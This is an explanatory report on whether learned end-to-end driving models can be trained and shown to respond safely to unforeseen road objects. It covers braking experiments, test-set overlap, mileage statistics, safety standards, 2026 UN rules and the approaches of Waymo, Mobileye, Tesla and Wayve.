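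Developers can also create variety by disturbing the model's own driving. In *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rotated, shortened and added noise to a planner's paths, then simulated what would follow. They used the results to train an add-on that proposes corrected paths and a second network that estimates which path will turn out best. On familiar streets, the score for avoiding collisions rose from 56.9 to 76.4 for UniAD and from 68.4 to 75.4 for VAD, but fell slightly for LTF, from 71.3 to 70.8. These data teach a model to recover from its own errors, but disturbing the car's path doesn't add new objects to the road.

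The choice of reward also matters. Xu and colleagues compare two language-based planners, Poutine and AutoVLA, that each had a reinforcement learning stage. Poutine was rewarded for the human raters' score, and AutoVLA for staying close to the recorded path. Poutine gained more from this stage and reached 7.99 on the benchmark, against AutoVLA's 7.56. Because Poutine trained on the same measure that the benchmark uses, its score is weak evidence of safety elsewhere. In ReCogDrive and SimWAM, rewarding the NAVSIM score was associated with weaker reactions to hazards, so a newly taught braking response might also fade if developers later repeat reinforcement learning on ordinary scenes.

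### What pretraining contributes

ReCogDrive's response to animals probably comes partly from its pretraining. The fine-tuning changed only the part that produces paths, so the information that an animal was blocking the road must already have been available in the unchanged network. That network was trained on images and text before driving data, and those images very likely included many photographs of horses and cows.

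*VOLA* (2026) makes a more direct comparison. It uses features from a vision-language network to predict properties of each part of a street image, such as how vulnerable an object is, and compares the results with those of four conventional image networks trained on the same labels. The vision-language features helped only a little on familiar objects in images with a different look, but had a clear advantage on novel objects. The conventional networks were also pretrained, on labelled photographs, so the results favour pretraining on images together with text over pretraining on images alone.

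Pretraining may also help a model learn from mixed driving data. Xu and colleagues observed that extra datasets clearly helped the language-based planners on their leaderboard but helped the diffusion-based ones only a little. The planners differed in many other ways, so pretraining may not explain the difference.

Before the fine-tuning, ReCogDrive had the same pretrained network and hardly reacted to the animals, so pretraining alone did not teach it to brake for them. The experiment also did not test a network without this pretraining. Such a network might have learned to stop for any large shape in the lane, in which case knowledge of animals would have contributed little.

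### Endless scenarios and a few behaviours

Theodoridis and colleagues conclude more broadly from their experiment that, although nobody can list every scenario a car might meet, those scenarios require a much smaller set of behaviours, such as emergency braking. Developers could teach each behaviour explicitly and rely on pretraining for the model's ability to recognise when it applies. A cow, a sofa and a stopped lorry could then all lead to the same response, even if the driving data contain only lorries.

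This seems like a sound strategy for collecting data. Adding about 12,000 braking examples with people and cars helped the model handle unseen animals more than relying on it to extrapolate without them. The strategy also fits the results from Fail2Drive, where models struggled most when a scenario required a behaviour absent from their training.

But the model must also choose the right behaviour at the right moment, and that choice is harder to cover with examples. UniAD learned to reproduce evasive paths but still crashed almost as often when it had to replan continuously. Braking is also unusually easy to teach when there is only one obstacle to consider. In one of Seyam and colleagues' comparisons, training the model to always brake as hard as possible worked nearly as well as training it on a carefully calculated escape (33.1% collisions against 30.8%). They attribute this to the lack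 of cross traffic. Braking that hard could cause a crash if a lorry were close behind.

Someone also has to imagine a hazard well enough to create examples of it. The five test animals were all standing, and the shortest was 0.9 metres tall. A crocodile lying flat is much lower, and a thin chain or a hole in the road looks nothing like the objects in the training scenes. The model may or may not brake for them. Automatic searches reduce this need. Seyam and colleagues' search found cut-ins and head-on threats without a list of types to look for, but it could vary only the movement of one vehicle. Fleet recordings can contain hazards that no engineer thought of, but each may appear only once, and only after a car has met it.

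Soft objects are a harder problem because ReCogDrive's extra training included no cases in which the car should drive over something in its path. The correct response was always to brake for an object in the path, but never for one beside the path. A model that learned this rule perfectly would brake for every empty plastic bag in its lane.

Adding bags to the training data would not settle the matter if full and empty ones look the same. Suppose that 95% of the bags are empty, with a target of 40 metres over the next four seconds, and 5% are full, with a target of stopping after 10 metres. (These numbers are invented.) A model trained on squared error would do best by planning

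0.95 × 40 + 0.05 × 10 = 38.5 metres

and would drive over every bag at almost full speed. A planner that samples its paths, as ReCogDrive does, would instead plan a stop about one time in twenty, whatever was in the bag. Neither would slow down gently to get a better look. To teach that response, developers would have to make slowing down the target for all such bags, including the empty ones.

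## Can a learned driving model be shown to be safe against objects nobody foresaw?

Targeted training can make a model brake for unfamiliar animals more often, but not reliably. A company that wants to remove the driver has to give good reasons to believe its car will respond acceptably even to objects that nobody put on a test list. Companies usually present those reasons in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

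### From hazard to test

Conventional assurance traces every hazard to a requirement, a part of the design and a test. ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in car electronics and software, works this way. The table compares a conventional emergency-braking system with an end-to-end model (the distances are illustrative).

| Step | Conventional system | End-to-end model |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The car does not brake for a pedestrian | The same |
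| Requirement | Detect pedestrians 40 metres away and stop from 50 km/h | The same |
| Design element | A pedestrian detector and a brake controller | All the weights of the network |
| Test | Measure the detector's range, then the stopping distance | Drive the whole model towards sample pedestrians |

An engineer can read the code of a brake controller and confirm that every detection within range triggers the brakes. An end-to-end model has no design element with only that job, so testers can only sample the behaviour of the whole model. A model that stops for 50 test pedestrians may still fail on the next one, and a code review can't rule that out. Retraining can also change the response to any hazard, so engineers can't limit their new tests to the part they changed.

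A safety requirement can cover objects nobody foresaw. For example, "do not hit anything solid in the lane" applies to a crocodile even if nobody thought of one. But testers must still choose a few objects to represent all solid ones, and the requirement doesn't cover a thin chain or a row of plastic posts that the car could drive through without much damage.

In *What's Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?* (2025), Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, finds a related problem in the definition of a safety case. He cites a British defence standard that defines safety for "a given operating environment", but a car's environment changes and nobody can define it completely.

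### How many miles would be enough?

One alternative is to skip the chain and count deaths. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the chance of driving one mile without a death was

R = 1 − 0.0000000109

A fleet with exactly this rate would drive n miles without a death with probability Rⁿ. For 95% confidence that the fleet is no worse than human drivers, n must be large enough to bring this probability down to 5%:

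n = ln(0.05) / ln(R) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover the required 275 million miles. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers takes many more miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet with a true fatality rate 20% lower than that of human drivers would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference.

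The formula assumes that the same system drives all the miles, which is why a model update weakens the evidence. Suppose a company releases a new model every 25 million miles (an invented figure). With no deaths in that distance, the 95% upper limit on the new model's fatality rate is

3 / 25 million = 12 deaths per 100 million miles

or 11 times the human rate. The older miles still count for something if the new model behaves like the old one, but the company then has to show that it does. In Waymo's case, a release that changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour led cars to pass stopped school buses.

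Less severe outcomes take fewer miles to check. Driving 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to support a human-level injury rate, and a large fleet can drive that far between updates. But if unfamiliar objects accounted for 1% of deaths (another invented figure), a company would need 27.5 billion miles without such a death to show that its cars were no worse than people at avoiding them.

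### The chance that the next object is new

A fleet can estimate how often it will meet new kinds of object from how many kinds it has met only once. The Good-Turing estimate, which grew out of wartime codebreaking, is

P(next object is of a new kind) ≈ N₁ / N

where N is the number of logged encounters and N₁ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once. If 400 of 10,000 encounters were of kinds seen once, the chance is 400 / 10,000, or about 4%.

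This works because we can remove any encounter from the log and treat it as if it had just happened. It would have been new to the fleet only if its kind appears nowhere else in the log, which is true of 400 of the 10,000 encounters.

The estimate depends on how engineers define a kind. Logging dogs by breed produces more new kinds than logging them all as "dog". The estimate also assumes that encounters are independent. If a fleet passed the same fallen tree 50 times, its log would look more complete than it is. Objects that the software never detected are missing from the log.

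How quickly the 4% falls with more driving depends on the shape of the long tail. The table compares three invented worlds, each starting at 4% after 10,000 encounters.

| How the kinds are distributed | Chance of a new kind after 10 times as much data | Data needed to reach 0.04% |
|---|---|---|
| About 3,100 equally common kinds | Practically zero | 2.4 times as much |
| Heavy tail: chance falls as 1/N^0.5 | 1.3% | 10,000 times as much |
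| Heavier tail: chance falls as 1/N^0.2 | 2.5% | 10 billion times as much |

Koopman argued in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that the real world may resemble the lower rows, in which case a company that drives, waits for a failure and then fixes it may never reach acceptable safety. For example, suppose ten common kinds of surprise cause half of all failures, and 100,000 rare kinds cause the other half in equal shares. Fixing the ten common kinds halves the failures, but fixing a hundred rare kinds after that removes only 0.1% of the rest.

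Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026) adds that a situation can be surprising without containing a new object. In one example, the same familiar elements, a person with a hand on a stop sign, can call for different behavior. If the sign is fixed in the ground, the car should stop and then go. If a construction worker is holding it, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign round. Koopman also doubts that retraining reliably removes a known fault, and speculates that end-to-end learning makes the problem worse.

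The heavy-tail argument is a convincing reason to doubt that training data can include every object. It is less convincing as a forecast of crashes, because the braking experiment by Theodoridis and colleagues suggests that a new object need not require a new response. The chance that the next encounter will expose a new kind of failure is more useful to know. A company could estimate it by applying the Good-Turing formula to mishandled encounters instead of all encounters, if it can recognise the failures that did not end in a crash.

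### When the test set is familiar

A company could instead rely on test scores, but these measure generalisation only if the test scenes differ from the training scenes in the relevant way. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, found that 89.6% of the test scenes in NAVSIM lie within 4 metres of a training scene, so most of them are new recordings of streets already in the training data.

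They divided the four cities in the data into separate areas for training and testing, which cut the overlap to 0.2%. They then trained each model twice, once on the usual training set and once on the new one, and compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on. Only the first version had often trained on other drives through the same places.

| Model | Score, usual training set | Score, separate areas | Loss |
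|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.45 | 81.39 | 6.1 |
| LTF | 81.02 | 77.19 | 3.8 |
| DrivoR | 93.16 | 89.72 | 3.4 |
| Ego-MLP, which has no cameras | 64.34 | 62.82 | 1.5 |

Ego-MLP cannot recognise a place, so its loss roughly shows how much the difference in training sets matters by itself. Subtracting that loss from the other models' losses leaves about 2 to 4.5 points. The losses were also concentrated in places where memory could help. DiffusionDrive lost 6.9 points where a drive in the usual training set had passed within 5 metres in the same direction, and 0.7 points elsewhere.

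Scores fell by a few points, mostly because more plans failed completely. DiffusionDrive scored zero in 10.6% of scenes, up from 5.4%. The models trained on the usual set also predicted roads that no camera could see almost as accurately as visible ones. They use only the current frame, so they must have learned those roads from earlier drives.

In *Driving on Memory* (2026), Löwens, Funke and Condurache removed Pittsburgh from DrivoR's training data, and its score did not drop on a benchmark that includes artificially rendered views. Poh and colleagues also removed Pittsburgh, but they tested DiffusionDrive and LTF on the original recordings, where both models lost about 11 points in that city. The two results are compatible, since the models and the images were different. It remains open whether memory also raises scores on rendered scenes.

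The study concerns places, but the same kind of leak could affect a test of unusual objects. A skip that stands on a street for a month may appear in both the training and test recordings. A model that steers around it in the test may have learned that particular skip, or just the path that drivers take at that spot. To test how a model handles new objects, researchers have to separate the data by place and by object, not just by clip.

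### What the standards require

Three documents go beyond ISO 26262 and deal with unknown hazards. They are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them.

ISO 21448 (2022) covers cars that behave dangerously even though nothing has broken, for example because a detector mistakes a white lorry for the sky. It sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers must make the known hazardous scenarios acceptably safe and search for the unknown ones, for instance with long road tests and randomised simulation. They must also argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, judged against a target they set themselves.

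ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies this approach to machine learning. Developers specify what the training and test data must cover, look for gaps, build an argument that the trained model meets its safety requirements, and monitor it after release. This is useful for gaps that someone can describe, such as children at night, but it can't list the objects that nobody thought of.

UL 4600 is a standard for safety cases. Koopman originated it, and it appeared in 2020, according to Embedded Online Conference's *Philip Koopman*. It lists many topics that a safety case must address, and developers must justify anything they leave out. They must also define measurements that would reveal a false assumption once the cars are on the road. The standard sets no minimum driving performance, so two companies could follow it and accept different risks.

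Such measurements can give a warning before anyone is hurt. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, the European Commission presented a test of them in October 2026 that used records of human driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883, and the time to collision with an AUC of 0.832. But if the car calculates the distance from its own detections, the data will not include a near miss with an unfamiliar object, such as a crocodile, that the car failed to detect.

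### The law in late 2026

The UN's vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) says they are built around a safety case and a safety management system, meaning the company's procedures for finding and controlling risks. The same publisher's earlier article, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, says the draft aimed for systems at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

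The rules come as two texts because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise each other's approvals. It is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments on 30 July, and the regulation takes effect six months later unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for members of another treaty, including the United States and China, which must turn it into national law.

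The drafts of both texts rely more on the safety case, the management system and monitoring in service than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The global regulation does require virtual, track and real-world testing, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). But it sets no "single, bright-line performance metric", as the law firm Sidley Austin notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

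This flexibility suits unforeseen hazards better than a short list of standard tests, which a company could train its model to pass. But the result then depends on how well an assessor can challenge the company's argument. Britain has already complained that Regulation No. 185 has no provisions for assessing some of its requirements. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules, but its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) called them a beginning and not "the definitive validation of this technology".

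The rules do not yet treat end-to-end models separately. In October 2026, Japan proposed that the UN group identify the issues these models raise, discuss whether they need their own requirements, and only then consider amendments. GlobalAutoRegs lists Japan's concerns as limited insight into the model's decisions, poor reproducibility, and difficulty finding the cause of an accident. The Netherlands has proposed checking how companies manage their data, training and updates. This would be practical for companies that release software often, because they would not need a new approval for each update. But the safety evidence is weakest just after an update, and good management does not guarantee that the model will drive safely.

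National rules are at different stages:

| Place | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| European Union | Regulation 2022/1426 has covered the approval of fully automated vehicles since 2022 |
| Britain | The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the level of careful and competent human drivers; the government planned full implementation for the second half of 2027 |
| China | A national regulation builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions |
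| United States | Manufacturers certify their own vehicles; NHTSA is revising its voluntary guidance and is taking comments until 31 July 2027 |

None of these appears to require a test with objects the developer kept out of the training data. The EU regulation comes closest. Its tests include an object that blocks the lane and one the car can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid or a small branch, where the car must not brake hard. These tests cover both errors a car can make with a plastic bag. But the example objects are ordinary, and a developer may train on them. In the United States, NHTSA has suggested 15 chapters for its guidance, including one on safety cases and one on advanced testing methods, but none specifically on end-to-end models or unfamiliar objects.

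Such a test would be feasible. An authority could keep a large, secret collection of objects, draw some at random and place them in front of the car on a track. If the car responds correctly to n objects in a row, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is the value p for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

After 59 correct responses, p is about 5%, and after 299 it is about 1%. Running that many trials is manageable compared with driving 275 million miles, because each trial puts an object in front of the car instead of waiting for one to appear. The result would apply only to objects like those in the collection, at the speeds and distances tested. The authority would also have to replace the objects regularly, or they would end up in training data.

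### The case for crash statistics

Companies disagree about which evidence should count most in a safety case. Waymo can cite the best crash record. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, adjusted for where in each city its cars drive. It reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. In the more serious category, its cars had about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

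This evidence is especially useful because it does not require anyone to foresee the objects. If the cars had often hurt people because of strange objects, the total would include those injuries. The data are public, and the difference is too large to attribute to chance. Crashes that injured pedestrians fell by 93%, so the improvement extends to people outside cars.

The same record says much less about unfamiliar objects specifically. Suppose no Waymo car had injured anyone because of one in those 271.3 million miles. The true rate could still be as high as

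3 / 271.3 million ≈ 1.1 per 100 million miles

which is about the rate of human traffic deaths from all causes in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. The published crash types don't settle the matter either. Waymo had 2 single-vehicle crashes with an injury, compared with 72 expected for human drivers. This category probably includes some collisions with objects, but people also have many such crashes because they are drunk, tired or speeding.

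Waymo acknowledges that the totals combine many software releases, exclude freeways and come from cities without appreciable snow, and that it has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison of deaths. It relies on its safety case, rather than the crash record alone, to decide whether a new release is safe enough. The results also describe a whole service that includes lidar, maps and remote workers, not a purely end-to-end model.

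A lower average risk can hide a group whose risk has risen. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, warn that automated cars could reduce total risk while shifting some of it onto other people. To use invented numbers, a fleet might cut total deaths from 100 to 50 while deaths among child pedestrians rise from 2 to 6. Waymo's pedestrian figures are reassuring, but they do not separate children from adults.

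### The case for separate checks

Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance systems, wants explicit rules to limit what a learned planner may do. Its researchers published a set of such rules, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, in 2017, partly because they considered it impractical to prove a car safe by driving enough miles. NVIDIA has adopted a similar structure. In January 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, described a car in which an end-to-end model runs beside an older, more traceable driving system, and a safety evaluator decides which one drives.

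This approach restores part of the conventional chain. Engineers can trace the requirement "keep a safe distance" to a few lines of code, then read and test them. Those lines stay the same when the company retrains the planner, so the evidence for them remains valid.

But the rules need to know where the obstacle is. Mobileye therefore builds one perception system on cameras and another on radar and lidar, and argues that both are unlikely to fail at once. If each misses one obstacle in 1,000, and the misses are independent, both miss

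1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 1,000,000

The assumption that the two systems fail independently is most doubtful for unfamiliar objects. If one obstacle in 10,000 is so low, thin or strange that both systems miss it, the combined miss rate is 100 times the calculated rate. Shared misses are less likely if the systems use different sensors, especially if one measures surfaces without classifying them, and more likely if both systems are trained on the same kinds of labelled object.

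### The case for scaling

Tesla and Wayve, a London company that develops driving software for car makers, rely mostly on larger end-to-end models and more varied data. They reasonably argue that programmers who write rules by hand can't anticipate every rare case either. The rule in Uber's software that treated unidentified objects as stationary is an example of this problem. A learned model may respond sensibly to objects that no rule covers, as ReCogDrive sometimes did with animals.

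Driving at scale also produces examples that no test team would invent. Tesla can collect recordings from millions of customers' cars. Wayve tests its models in cities they were not trained on, which is the right kind of test for a claim about new places because it avoids the overlap that Poh and colleagues found in NAVSIM.

However, training on more data does not show that a model is safe. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 trained on more driving than its predecessor and reacted less to a person standing in the road. If the kinds of objects on the road follow a heavy-tailed distribution, ten times as much data might reduce the chance of meeting a new kind only from 4% to 2.5%. Most of Tesla's miles also have a driver who can intervene, so a low crash rate reflects the safety of the driver and software together. If the driver brakes for a crocodile that the model would have hit, the crash statistics don't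 include the model's failure.

Tesla and Wayve could test the scaling argument directly. They could remove every recording of an animal on the road from the training data, train models on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 hours of what is left, and measure how often each model fails to brake for an animal. A steep fall in failures as the hours increase would be strong evidence that training on more data produces a general response to obstacles, and no change would be strong evidence against it. Neither company appears to have published such an experiment.
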